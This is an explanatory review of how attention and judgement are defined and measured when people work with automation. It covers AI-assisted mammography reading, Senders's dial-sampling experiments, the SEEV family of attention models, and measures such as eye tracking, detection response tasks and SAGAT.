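# Attention and judgement in human-automation interaction, and how they are measured

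## What do attention and judgement mean when a person works with automation?

Cognitive engineering is the study of how people think at work, with the aim of designing systems. *Cognitive Engineering* (Wilson, Helton and Wiggins, 2013) traces its origins to the nineteenth-century observatory. Astronomers who timed the same star as it crossed a marker in the telescope recorded different times, and the differences were large enough to upset calculations that navigators needed. At Greenwich, George Airy had astronomers time an artificial star to measure each one's error. In many jobs, software now does part of the detecting and diagnosing, and the people who work with it must decide what to look at and what to believe.

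A radiologist might read screening mammograms with an AI system that marks regions it scores as suspicious. She decides whether to call the patient back for more tests. If the system leaves a cancer unmarked and she passes the case as normal, she may never have looked at the tumour. Or she may have looked straight at it and judged it harmless, perhaps because the system had not marked it. A designer who wanted to prevent such misses would need to know which of the two happened.

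Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, recorded the eye movements of ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme as they read 60 cases without AI and, six weeks later, the same 60 with it. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Their eye movements changed much less, from 0.47 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) per second without AI to 0.44 with it.

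The fixation rate can't show whether the readers looked as well as before and judged worse, because it doesn't record where their eyes came to rest, and a reader can miss a tumour at any rate. On the 14 cases where the AI had raised a false alarm, the readers did better with AI than without. Their specificity, the share of cancer-free cases they correctly cleared, rose from 21% to 39%. If the readers had simply become more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round, that would produce both the decline in performance and this improvement, even if they looked at the images and read the evidence as before. The figures don't settle which of these changed, because there were only ten readers and the AI round always came second.

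### Attention

People cannot take in everything around them. Strayer and Drews (2007), in *Attention*, start from this limit and distinguish three abilities. Selective attention is the ability to process some sources of information while ignoring others, as when a pilot picks out one engine gauge from a crowded panel. Divided attention is the ability to do two or more tasks at once, often with one task gaining at the expense of the other. For example, a driver who starts a phone call drives worse. Sustained attention is the ability to stay focused over a long period, such as a shift spent watching X-ray images of luggage for weapons that rarely appear.

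Work with automation draws on all three abilities, and researchers mostly study attention allocation, which is how a person divides a limited capacity for looking and thinking among competing tasks or sources of information. The 1972 crash of Eastern Airlines Flight 401 near Miami is the standard example of poor allocation. The crew had a problem with the landing gear and left the flying to the autopilot. According to Strayer and Drews, somebody then inadvertently disabled the autopilot, and the aircraft began to sink at 200 feet per minute. The pilots were so absorbed in the landing gear problem that they did not respond to a warning until it was too late.

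People usually attend to what they look at, but not always. In an experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, people watched a video and counted the passes between basketball players in white jerseys. Someone in a gorilla suit walked into the middle of the game and beat their chest, and 58% of the viewers did not notice. Radiologists have a similar problem. *Discrimination of Radiologists' Experience Level Using Eye-Tracking Technology and Machine Learning* describes two kinds of perceptual error in its introduction, in which the radiologist either does not examine the diseased area at all or examines it but fails to recognise the disease. A cognitive error, by contrast, is faulty reasoning from what the radiologist did observe. Looking without recognising falls between attention and judgement, which makes the two harder to measure separately.

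### Judgement, decision and action

A judgement is an estimate of some state of the world, made from uncertain cues. A cue is any available piece of information that is statistically related to that state. When a pilot gets an engine fire warning, the warning light is a cue, and so are the exhaust temperature, the vibration and any smoke. None of them is conclusive. The light, for example, might come from a faulty sensor. The pilot's estimate of how likely the engine is to be on fire is a judgement. Choosing to shut the engine down is a decision, and pulling the lever is an action.

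The same judgement can lead to different decisions. A pilot who thinks an engine fire is rather unlikely may still shut the engine down if a runway is close and the other engine is healthy. Far out over the ocean, the same pilot with the same estimate might wait. The decision depends on both the judgement and how serious each possible mistake would be, so an observer who sees only the lever move cannot infer what the pilot believed. The action can also differ from the decision, as when a pilot decides correctly but accidentally pulls the wrong lever.

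Medical studies often report separate figures for judgement and decision. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues had 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, with and without an AI system. They measured the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is roughly the chance that a reader finds a randomly chosen cancer case more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one. It therefore reflects how well the reader tells the cases apart, whatever threshold she uses for recall. The AUC rose clearly with AI, from 0.93 to 0.97. Sensitivity and specificity, which do depend on the threshold, rose a little (from 81.7% to 87.2% and from 89.0% to 91.1%), but chance could account for either change. Part of the contrast is probably statistical, since a yes or no carries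 less information than a graded rating. Still, reporting only the recall decisions would have hidden most of the benefit.

### Automation that acts and automation that advises

The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a design standard from the US aviation regulator, defines automation as a device or system that independently performs a function a human used to perform. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, instead define it as technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. An autopilot and a mammography aid both count under either definition, although they leave very different jobs to the person.

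In supervisory control, the automation acts and a person monitors it, ready to step in. Pilots work this way for most of a flight, as do the operators of many industrial plants. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew's task was to notice when a system that normally worked had stopped working, but they did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes moving people from active control to passive monitoring as a potentially problematic design choice, especially where society still holds them responsible for the result. Much research on supervisory control concerns complacency, which means checking the automation less often than a stated standard requires.

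In decision support, the automation gives an alert, a diagnosis or a recommendation, and the person makes the final decision. The mammography systems are decision aids of this kind. The person is already engaged in the task, so boredom is less of a problem; the difficulty is combining the advice with the evidence. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) ran a pilot study in which three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays, once with boxes that imitated the output of an AI system and once without. When a box correctly marked a lesion, the readers' eyes reached it 1.3 seconds sooner on average. Twelve of the X-rays showed no lesion but were given a box in the session with boxes. One radiologist misread ten of these with the boxes and five without. The other two misread one and two with the boxes and none without. The numbers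 are very small, and all three readers saw the boxes in their first session, but the results suggest that people can differ a good deal in how they use the same advice. *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, defines automation bias as the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestions.

Many systems fall between acting and advising, and a finer scheme helps to classify them. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides work into four stages, each of which a designer can automate to varying degrees.

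| Stage | An example in the cockpit | An example in mammography |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Sensors record engine temperature and bring an abnormal reading to the front of the display | Software highlights a region of the image |
| Analysing information | Software combines several readings into a diagnosis of engine fire | Software gives the region a suspicion score |
| Selecting an action | The display recommends shutting the engine down | Software recommends recalling the woman |
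| Carrying out the action | The system shuts the engine down | The system sends out the recall letter |

Each stage of automation affects a different part of what the person does. A highlight steers her attention. A score gives her a ready-made judgement, and a recommendation gives her a decision she can accept without making any estimate of her own. Once the system also carries out the action, she supervises it. The scheme was proposed because automation changes what people do, as well as taking work off their hands. For instance, a highlight may save a radiologist some searching but give her the new task of working out whether the spot deserved highlighting.

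The stages are based on an idealised model of how people process information. In a reply to the human factors researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. It is safer to use the scheme to describe what a machine does than to predict what its user will do.

### Constructs and their measures

Attention and judgement are constructs, which are properties that researchers infer from measures because they cannot observe them directly. For example, an eye tracker records where a person's eyes point, and researchers infer from the recording what the person was attending to. Similarly, a radiologist's rating of a lesion is evidence of what she believes about it, but the rating may not match her belief if she rates carelessly or uses the scale in her own way.

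To study a construct, researchers need an operational definition, which *A Review of Situation Awareness Literature Relevant to Pilot Surveillance Functions* (Uhlarik and Comerford, 2002) explains as a definition in terms of observable behaviour. The choice of definition can matter a great deal. Gommers and colleagues found that radiologists' gaze covered less of the breast with AI support, 9.5% of its area against 11.1% without. Matsumoto and colleagues found that the boxes made readers cover more of the lungs, by 10.5 percentage points. The two teams measured coverage differently. Gommers and colleagues counted the area within 2.5 degrees of visual angle of a fixation, whereas Matsumoto and colleagues laid a grid over the lungs and counted every square that the path of the gaze crossed, including squares where the eyes never stopped. The studies also differed in the organ, the software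 and the readers, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the definitions. Quoting both as results about "coverage" would be misleading without saying what each team counted.

Researchers mainly want a measure to be reliable and valid. A reliable measure gives consistent results, so a pilot who flew the same scenario twice with the same understanding of it would get the same score for that understanding both times. Validity is the extent to which a measure captures what the researcher intends it to capture, and Uhlarik and Comerford distinguish four types.

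- Face validity means that a measure looks right. Time spent looking at a lesion has plenty of it as a measure of attention.
- Construct validity means that it does in fact assess the construct. Here looking time is on weaker ground, because people can look at a thing and not notice it.
- Predictive validity means that the measure predicts behaviour in real settings, for instance which cancers a radiologist will miss in the clinic.
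- Concurrent validity means that it correlates with existing measures.

A measure can be reliable and still invalid. An eye tracker might give the same reading every time for a person whose mind is elsewhere. Measuring can also change what is being measured. For example, pilots who are asked to think aloud may attend to things they normally wouldn't.

### Situation awareness, mental workload and trust

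Wilson and colleagues call sustained attention a narrow construct because it describes one component of a single person's thinking. The field also uses broader constructs that describe people in their working environment, and three of them appear constantly in studies of automation. Critics have called all three "folk models" without scientific standing. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens set out to rebut that criticism in 2008.

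The idea of situation awareness began with pilots, who talked about having "the big picture". In the most widely cited definition, by the engineer Mica Endsley, it means perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, understanding what they mean and projecting their state into the near future. Uhlarik and Comerford give the example of a pilot who sees terrain ahead, recognises that it is hazardous and estimates when the aircraft would hit it. Endsley treats situation awareness as the knowledge a person ends up with, distinct from the processes that produce it, such as attention. Situation awareness is much harder to separate from judgement. A judgement is a single estimate, such as whether an engine is on fire, while situation awareness covers a whole changing scene. But recognising that terrain is hazardous is surely a judgement too. Stanton, Salmon and colleagues report in *State-of-Science*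 that no definition is universally accepted, and some researchers now apply the term to whole teams, or to systems that include the instruments.

Mental workload is the demand that tasks place on a person's limited mental capacity. One definition, cited in *Examining Mental Workload Relating to Digital Health Technologies in Health Care*, is the proportion of that capacity a person needs to meet the demands of the system. *Human Mental Workload*, a survey of the literature, counts at least 48 definitions. Workload differs from attention allocation, which is where a person directs their capacity. Two pilots can be equally busy while one watches the altitude and the other watches a landing gear light. Workload also doesn't measure whether a judgement is correct, although heavy load may well make judgement worse. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, Endsley, Dixon and colleagues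 (2024) found that situation awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose among people operating unmanned vehicles on an inspection task.

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine or another person, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust is an attitude towards the automation, whereas the judgements discussed so far are estimates about the engine or the breast. Trust can affect both attention and judgement, since someone who trusts an aid may check it less often and give its output more weight. Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance, which is the behaviour of using or following the automation. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but not have time to switch it on.

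## What determines where an operator looks?

Around 1950, the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues recorded where 40 pilots looked while landing. They used how often the pilots looked at an instrument as a measure of its importance for flying, and designers later used the results to move the most-watched instruments to the middle of the panel. Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018), in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*, recount that decades later Neville Moray suspected the pilots might have looked at some instruments more often only because the pointers on them moved faster. Nobody could check, because Fitts had not recorded how the pointers moved. Moray's suspicion came from experiments in the 1960s by John Senders, who found that he could predict how often people looked at a dial from how fast its pointer moved.

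### Senders's dials

Senders described each pointer by its bandwidth, the highest frequency in its movement. Roughly speaking, a pointer with a bandwidth of 0.5 hertz (Hz) never swings back and forth faster than once every two seconds. He then applied the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem from communication engineering, which states how often someone must sample a changing signal to reconstruct it. If a pointer swings back and forth once every two seconds, a person who looks at it only that often will always see it in the same place and may think it is still. The theorem requires at least two looks per swing, so a person needs at least 2W looks per second to keep track of a pointer with bandwidth W.

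In the experiment Senders published in 1964, five undergraduates watched four dials with randomly moving pointers, whose bandwidths were 0.08, 0.16, 0.32 and 0.64 Hz. They pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a set limit. They did this for an hour a day over 30 days while a camera filmed their eyes, and Senders analysed three minutes of film from each hour. The line that best fitted the results was

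glance rate = 0.05 + 2.44W

where the glance rate is in looks per second. The correlation was 0.98, and the slope was not far from the 2 that the theorem gives.

Senders later reported four more experiments, in which five high school students watched six dials with bandwidths from 0.03 to 0.48 Hz. The points again fell almost exactly on a straight line (r = 0.99), but it was a very different one:

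glance rate = 0.18 + 0.61W

On this line, operators looked at the fastest pointer 0.47 times per second, about half the necessary rate of 0.96, and at the slowest 0.20 times per second, more than three times the necessary rate.

Senders thought that memory might explain the change. The second set of dials included two very slow ones, and people may forget where a slow pointer was and go back to it early. Those extra looks would leave fewer for the fast dials. Another proposal is that people read a pointer's speed as well as its position. With both, they need only W looks per second, so the expected slope falls from 2 to 1. But the students with four dials could presumably read speed too, and their slope was above 2.

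Neither explanation accounts for how much less often the second group looked at the dials overall. The bandwidths add up to 1.2 Hz in both sets of dials, so by the theorem both groups needed 2.4 looks per second. The fitted lines imply about 3.1 looks per second with four dials and 1.8 with six. Senders also suggested mental overload, which might have slowed people down. The groups may also simply have differed, since each had five people and they received different amounts of training.

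### What the pointer is doing now

Senders doubted that anyone followed the theorem literally, which would mean looking at each dial on a fixed schedule. A person will probably look back sooner after seeing a pointer close to its limit than after seeing it far away. He called this conditional sampling, but he couldn't test it because his equipment didn't record the eyes and the pointers together.

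Eisma and colleagues showed 86 students seven 90-second videos of six dials with Senders's bandwidths, and tracked their eyes while they pressed the spacebar each time a pointer crossed the limit. The averages closely matched Senders's. The slope of glance rate against bandwidth rose only from 0.61 in the first video to 0.68 in the last. The students were responding to what the pointers were doing at the time, rather than following a schedule. They were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was at the limit as when it was 45 degrees away. They also looked more at any pointer that was moving fast at that moment. When a pointer with a low bandwidth briefly sped up, they looked at it about as much as they looked at the fast dials.

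The students had practised for 20 seconds on a single dial. Senders had trained his observers for at least ten hours because he believed people had to learn the bandwidths first, and he wrote of his theory that "No novices need apply." If novices produce the same line, they can't be relying mainly on learned bandwidths. Eisma and colleagues suggested that the students noticed movement in their peripheral vision and then looked towards it.

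*Expectancy or Salience?* (Eisma, Bakay and de Winter, 2023) tested this by removing peripheral vision. In half of the trials, the 33 participants saw the screen through a circular window that was slightly larger than one dial and moved with their gaze. The slope fell from 0.47 with the full view to 0.095 with the window, so participants spread their looks almost evenly across the dials, whatever the bandwidth. With the window, they caught 31% of the crossings, compared with 47% in full view. They also stayed longer on each dial, perhaps because nothing elsewhere drew their gaze.

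This is good evidence that the movement itself guides where people look when they are new to a display. It is weaker evidence about experienced operators, because each video lasted only a minute and the dials changed places between videos, so participants had little time to learn. Even so, they shifted their gaze towards the faster dials during each minute, both with and without the window.

An earlier experiment gave people more practice. Byrne and Kirlik (2004), in *Integrated Modeling of Cognition and the Information Environment*, pointed out that Senders's faster pointers also crossed their limits more often, so his observers might have adapted to the crossings they had to detect rather than to bandwidth. To separate the two, Byrne and Kirlik had 15 students watch four dials for an hour a day over five days, and varied how well a dial's bandwidth predicted its number of crossings. In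 the group where the correlation was only about 0.25, bandwidth helped predict where people looked early on, but it no longer did by the last day.

So people can apparently learn to stop following fast movement when it gives them little information about what they need to detect. But that group had only five people, so a small effect may have gone undetected. The dials were also more than 20 degrees apart, about twice as far as in the Eisma experiments, so the movement may have been harder to notice in peripheral vision.

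### The SEEV model

Bandwidth is one of several influences on where operators look. In 2018, Eisma and colleagues also varied the layout of the dials. The slope was 1.00 when the fast dials were in the middle of the screen and 0.44 when they were at the edges. People tend to avoid long eye movements, so they looked at the central dials more than they needed to and at the outer ones less. However, the slopes didn't fall steadily from the easiest layout to the hardest. Each layout also appeared in only one video, with its own pointer movements, so those movements may account for some of the difference.

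The psychologist Christopher Wickens and his colleagues combined such influences in the SEEV model, which predicts looking from salience, effort, expectancy and value. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, built it into MIDAS, a program that simulates an operator at work. They give the equation as

P(A) = s·S − ef·EF + ex·EX + v·V

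P(A) is the chance that the person will look at area A, such as a display or a window. The capital letters stand for properties of the area and of what happens there. The small letters are weights for how strongly each property affects where the person looks.

- Salience (S) is how much something stands out. In MIDAS it belongs to events, such as an alert, and an analyst scores it from 1 for a change with no increase in brightness to 4 for something that flashes.
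- Effort (EF) is the work of moving the eyes or head to the area. It is the only term that counts against looking. MIDAS divides the angle from the person's current point of gaze by 90 degrees, with a maximum of 1.
- Expectancy (EX) is how often the person expects something new to happen there. Bandwidth stands in for it. An altimeter in a steady descent has an expectancy of zero, because the pilot knows what it will show next.
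- Value (V) is how much it matters to see what happens there. Analysts multiply the importance of each task by the area's relevance to it and add up the results. If avoiding a collision has an importance of 0.8 and holding speed and heading 0.2, and the front window has a relevance of 0.6 to the first and 0.1 to the second, its value is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5.

The result is best treated as a score for how attractive the area is. It isn't yet a probability, because the terms can add up to more than 1 or less than 0. Wickens, Gutzwiller and Santamaria (2015), in *Discrete task switching in overload*, explain that the simulated eye chooses again about three times per second, and that it stays or moves in proportion to the scores of all the competing areas.

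### An example with two displays

Suppose a pilot has a flight display and an engine display. The numbers here are invented, and every weight is 1. The flight display has an expectancy of 0.8 and a value of 0.7, for a total of 1.5. The engine display changes less often and matters somewhat less, so it has an expectancy of 0.2 and a value of 0.5, for a total of 0.7. Neither display is showing an alert, so salience is zero for both.

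If the displays are 45 degrees apart, the penalty for moving between them is 45/90 = 0.5. For a pilot looking at the flight display, staying there scores 1.5 and moving to the engine display scores 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. The chance that she moves is 0.2/1.7, or 12%. From the engine display, the chance that she moves back is 1.0/1.7, or 59%. In the long run she moves equally often in each direction, so she spends 17% of her time on the engine display.

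A designer could move the engine display closer, to 9 degrees away, which cuts the effort to 0.1, or leave it in place and add a flashing alert with a salience of 1.

| Design | Chance that the next look goes from the flight display to the engine display | Share of time on the engine display |
|---|---|---|
| 45 degrees apart | 0.2/1.7 = 12% | 17% |
| 9 degrees apart | 0.6/2.1 = 29% | 30% |
| 45 degrees apart, alert flashing | 1.2/2.7 = 44% | Still 17% when there is no alert |

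The alert has the larger effect on where the pilot looks next, but it doesn't make her more likely to see an engine fault that the alert system can't detect. The closer display makes her more likely to see any fault that shows in the readings, including ones that nobody designed an alert for.

### Adding or multiplying

Another version of the model drops salience and effort. It multiplies expectancy (how often something happens in a place) by value (how much it matters) to get the expected value of looking there. Wickens and colleagues treat this as a standard for where people should look, and report that experts come closer to it than less skilled operators.

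The additive and multiplicative versions can give quite different results. In the example, with effort left out, adding gives the engine display 0.7/2.2, or 32% of the pilot's time, while multiplying gives it 0.10/0.66, or 15%. If the engine readings never changed, adding would still give the display 25%, but multiplying would give it nothing, however serious a fault would be. The choice of version therefore matters a lot for automation that almost never fails. Under the multiplicative version, a pilot should hardly ever check such automation, and it may be rational not to.

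Byrne and Kirlik could compare the additive and multiplicative formulas directly because their dials carried different numbers of points and had different bandwidths. The additive formula predicted looking time better for all three groups of five people, both early and late in practice. It has an advantage because it fits two weights and the multiplicative formula fits one, but it still predicted better after a correction for this. These interim results came from half of the planned participants doing a simple task, so they give some reason to prefer the additive formula but don't settle the matter.

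### How well the model fits

The reported fits are very high for trained pilots. In *Attentional Models of Multitask Pilot Performance Using Advanced Display Technology*, Wickens, Goh and colleagues (2003) had 12 pilots fly a simulator while watching for other aircraft and reading back radio messages. An expected value model, derived from the team's earlier experiment, accounted for 94% of the variance in where the pilots looked, and for 90% in a second experiment. The fit was lower, at 75%, for pilots in a simulated Boeing 747 with a more automated cockpit. Outside aviation, Eisma and colleagues list Horrey, Wickens and Consalus's 2006 study of drivers using in-car technology among the experiments that support SEEV. In *Theory-based Models of Attention in Visual Workspaces*, Steelman and McCarley (2017) report that the model also predicted performance well in laboratory monitoring tasks,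 and recommend it for narrowing down the layouts a designer needs to consider.

A figure like 94% is easy to overrate because it describes how well a model fits the average share of time that pilots spent on each area. Pilots look at some areas far more than at others, so a model can do well by getting the big differences right, even if it couldn't predict where any one pilot would look next. Senders's line also fitted the averages almost perfectly, and only a recording of the pointers showed that people weren't sampling by bandwidth alone.

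The analysts who use the model also choose many of its inputs. In MIDAS they set expectancy to none, low, moderate or high, and they judge how relevant each display is to each task. An analyst who knows roughly where pilots look could unintentionally choose values that reproduce that pattern. The results are therefore strongest when the team fixed the values beforehand, which the 2003 study partly did by taking its model from an earlier experiment.

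It is also hard to say how much each term contributes. Eisma and colleagues note that a dial with a high bandwidth moves faster, which makes it more salient, and that people may assume a fast dial is important. They used salience, effort and expectancy to organise their results but did not fit the equation to them, so their experiment is better evidence for those three influences than for the equation. The experiment did not test the effect of value, because they treated all six dials as equally important.

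### Noticing the unexpected

Safety often depends on noticing rare events that nobody is looking for. N-SEEV (the N stands for noticing) extends the model to these events. The simulated eye scans the cockpit as before, and then an event occurs, such as a light coming on. If the eye reaches it within 7.5 seconds, the event counts as noticed, and otherwise it counts as missed. Analysts repeat the simulation many times to estimate how often pilots would miss the event.

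*Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) compared these predictions with results from 25 flight simulator studies of unexpected events, such as another aircraft on the runway. Pilots missed 32% of the events overall. The researchers picked three comparisons for the model to reproduce.

| Comparison | Events missed | Events missed |
|---|---|---|
| Where a later event happened | In the cockpit: 41% | Outside the window: 23% |
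| How surprising an event outside was | First of its kind: 50% | Later in the experiment: 23% |
| Surprising events outside, by type of cockpit display | With a "highway in the sky": 55% | Without one: 33% |

A highway in the sky is a display that shows the planned route as a path for the pilot to follow. It seems to hold pilots' attention so strongly that they miss things outside the aircraft.

N-SEEV predicted the direction of all three differences, although two of the comparisons share the 23% rate. All six of its estimates were within 14 percentage points of the observed rates, and four were within 7. The correlation between predicted and observed rates was 0.73, but with only six points, that is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.2 to 0.97.

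The 7.5-second limit is another problem. Wickens and colleagues write that they had no firm basis for it except that it gave the best fit to an earlier experiment and to the results from the 25 studies, so they had partly tuned the model to the data they were testing it on. They also found that the model underestimated the effect of surprise. One reason may be that more of the studies with truly surprising events used the highway display, which itself increases misses. I would trust the model more to rank two cockpit designs than to predict their miss rates.

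N-SEEV also counts an event as noticed once the eyes reach it. But people can look at something without noticing it, as the viewers who missed the gorilla show, and they can also take in information without looking directly at it. When Eisma and colleagues tried a version of their task with larger dials, one participant performed it satisfactorily while looking only at the centre of the screen, so an eye tracker would have recorded no looks at the dials.

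### Switching between tasks

The crew of Flight 401 kept working on the landing gear while their aircraft lost altitude. They had to divide their attention between whole tasks, and a model of where people look only partly covers this. Wickens and colleagues extended SEEV to such cases in the Strategic Task Overload Management model (STOM), which predicts whether an overloaded person will switch tasks, and to which one.

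STOM models how attractive tasks are, rather than places. Salience becomes how noticeable the reminder to do a task is, and effort becomes the effort of switching tasks. Value splits into priority, the task's official importance, and interest, how engaging the person finds it. The model adds difficulty and leaves out expectancy.

The team set the weights by pooling results from 31 experiments. When people could stay with a task or switch, they stayed about 60% of the time. When they chose between an easier and a harder task, they chose the easier one 63% of the time. The evidence on the other influences was too limited to estimate weights, so the model includes only their direction. For example, people are more likely to switch to a task that is interesting or has a high priority.

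The 60% figure comes mostly from laboratory experiments in which people switched between simple tasks every second or so. In many of these, researchers told people to do both tasks equally often and in a random order. People with no preference would then have stayed on the same task half the time, so staying 60% of the time reflects a modest reluctance to switch. It's not clear how this applies to a crew that spends minutes on one problem. There is also some evidence that priority is a weak influence. In experiments with four competing tasks, people favoured an easy, conspicuous task over one they rated as more interesting and more important.

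## How is attention measured?

Researchers have mostly used eye trackers to test the models of where people look. Other instruments each measure a different effect of attention: what people open, how fast they react, what they know about the situation or how their bodies respond.

### Eye tracking

Most eye trackers shine infrared light at the eyes and film the reflections. Software uses the video to estimate where the person is looking, often 60 or more times per second, and groups the estimates into fixations. The researcher draws boxes, called areas of interest, around the parts of the display that matter and counts the looks at each.

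Suppose that in one minute a pilot looks at the engine display 12 times, for 9 seconds in total.

- Glance rate is the number of looks divided by the time, here 12/60 = 0.2 per second. Senders used this measure for his dials.
- Dwell share is the proportion of the time that the eyes spend on an area, here 9/60 = 15%. It is the quantity that the SEEV model predicts.
- Time to first fixation is the delay between an event and the first look at it. If an engine alert comes on and the pilot's eyes reach it 2.4 seconds later, the score is 2.4 seconds.
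- Scan entropy describes how varied the looking is, and it comes in two forms.

As *Modeling Learner-Technology Interaction Through Multilevel Gaze Transition Dynamics* (2026) explains, stationary entropy captures how evenly people spread their attention over the areas, and transition entropy captures how predictably they switch between them. If pᵢ is the share of looks that go to area i, and pᵢⱼ is the chance that the eyes go from area i to area j next, then

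stationary entropy = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

transition entropy = −Σᵢ pᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂ pᵢⱼ

Two pilots who look equally often at each of four displays both have a stationary entropy of 2 bits, the maximum for four areas. Even if their dwell shares are also identical, their transition entropies can differ. A pilot who always cycles through the displays in the same order has a transition entropy of 0, while one who is equally likely to look next at any of the three other displays has a transition entropy of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

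Transition entropy depends heavily on how the researcher divides the image into areas. *Modeling Learner-Technology Interaction Through Multilevel Gaze Transition Dynamics* cites a study in which entropy differed significantly between viewers who recognised a painting and those who didn't, but with only one of the six grids the researchers laid over it. Anyone who tries several grids has a fair chance of finding an effect with one of them by luck.

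Dwell share is easier to understand, but it can mislead too. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants reviewed shift plans with AI advice, with and without explanations of the advice. With explanations, the median share of fixation time on the advice rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, and the share on the plan itself fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. The paper suggests that the explanations reduced the need to check the plan by eye. However, the shares must add up to 100%, so time spent reading extra text lowers the share left for everything else. If participants took about 12% longer with the explanations, they would have spent as many seconds on the plan as they did without them.

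Looking less at the original evidence isn't necessarily harmful. *Visual Attention in Human−Machine Interaction* (Eisma, 2021) describes a simulated air traffic task in which one group had an extra diagram to help them detect conflicts between aircraft. This group spent much of their time looking at the diagram and looked less at other relevant parts of the screen, but they detected more conflicts than the group without it, with about as many false alarms.

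The larger difficulty is that a fixation does not prove that the person took anything in. Like the viewers who missed the gorilla, someone can look straight at a thing while attending to something else. A long look may mean either that the person finds the thing interesting or that they are struggling to understand it. The recorded gaze position can also be wrong. On a screen 60 centimetres away, an error of one degree moves it by about a centimetre, enough to put it on the wrong line of text.

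### Logs of what people open

Software can record when a person opens each file, tab or panel. From this log, a researcher can calculate what share of the relevant items the person opened, in what order, and how long each stayed open. Logs are good evidence about what people did not use. If a doctor opens only two of five laboratory results before accepting an AI system's diagnosis, the other three can't have influenced her unless she already knew them.

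Records of which items people opened are better evidence of what they ignored than of what they read. In the experiment in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice, saw an AI suggestion and could then choose again. Most participants missed an attention test hidden in the explanations. The vast majority did not read every explanation in detail, even though they were all on screen.

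The researchers first assumed that people who decided very quickly hadn't taken the task seriously. But participants chose correctly 65.5% of the time before the suggestion and 72.3% after it, and the researchers concluded that many could solve the tasks at a glance. They also admitted that they had hidden the test too well. Decision time, which logs record automatically, is ambiguous in the same way. Participants took about 46% less time when the AI agreed with them, which could mean that they skipped the explanation or that they had little left to decide.

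A log can show which piece of information someone looked at only if the interface makes them open each piece separately. Researchers therefore sometimes hide each piece behind a click. But clicking takes more effort than looking at something already in view, so this method may reduce the checking that researchers want to observe.

Recording the screen avoids this, although someone has to code the recordings by hand. Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) did so in *The Vibe Paradox* for 11 people, who each programmed in two sessions. In one session they used a chat assistant and applied its changes themselves, and in the other they used an agent that edited the files directly. They tended to check the chat assistant's changes by reading the code, and the agent's changes by trying out the running app. An eye tracker with boxes drawn only around the code would have missed much of this checking.

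### Secondary tasks

A secondary task is a simple extra task that people do alongside their main one. If the main task takes up most of their capacity, they do worse at the extra one. Matthews, De Winter and Hancock (2019), in *What do subjective workload scales really measure?*, point out that a secondary task can reveal a change in load even when performance on the main task stays the same. For example, a driver may stay in lane as well as usual during a difficult phone call but have less capacity left for anything else.

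The detection response task is a standard measure of attention in research on driver distraction. Every three to five seconds, the person gets a signal, such as a light, a sound or a buzz against the skin, and presses a button attached to a finger. Under the international standard, ISO 17488, a press less than 100 milliseconds after the signal counts as accidental, and no press within 2,500 milliseconds counts as a miss. The scores are the average reaction time of the valid responses and the share of signals the person detected.

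White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, used the buzzing version on 20 computer science students who read six pieces of Java code. For three of the pieces, the students could use Google's Gemini chatbot on a second screen. After each piece, they answered four questions about the code without the chatbot.

Reaction times were 11.2% longer in the tasks with AI. The students also caught slightly fewer of the buzzes (93% with AI and 97% without). Their quiz scores were almost identical (3.22 out of 4 with AI and 3.23 without), but they got full marks on about half of the quizzes, so a benefit from AI would have been hard to detect.

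The slower responses are good evidence that the students had less capacity to spare. That isn't surprising, since they had to read the chatbot's answers as well as the code, on two screens. Their reaction times were still 6.9% longer during the quiz, when the chatbot was gone. White and colleagues call this a carryover effect. Alternatively, some students may have known the code less well and had to work out more of it during the quiz, when they could still see it. About a quarter of the students described letting the chatbot's explanations replace their own reading.

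The detection task and the main task can interfere with each other. Students couldn't easily press the button while typing to the chatbot, and they typed only in the AI condition. White and colleagues removed those moments, which made up 2.6% of the data. If they had kept them, the apparent effect of AI would have been 13.5%, partly because the students' hands were busy. The buzzes also take some attention, and people may slow down on the main task to respond to them. Researchers can test for this by having people do the main task with and without the buzzes.

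Single reaction times vary a lot, so researchers have to average many of them. White and colleagues analysed about 67 reaction times per student per task, which is enough to compare two conditions but not to find the moment someone became overloaded.

### Questions about the situation

Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests what an operator knows about the situation they are in. The experimenter freezes the simulator at moments the operator can't predict, blanks the displays and asks questions. A pilot might have to give her altitude, say which nearby aircraft is a threat and predict where it will be in two minutes. Her score is the percentage of her answers that match the true state of the simulation.

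A pilot who answers 14 of 20 questions correctly scores 70%. With so few questions, that score is compatible with a true rate from about 46% to 88%, so researchers need to average over many freezes and many people.

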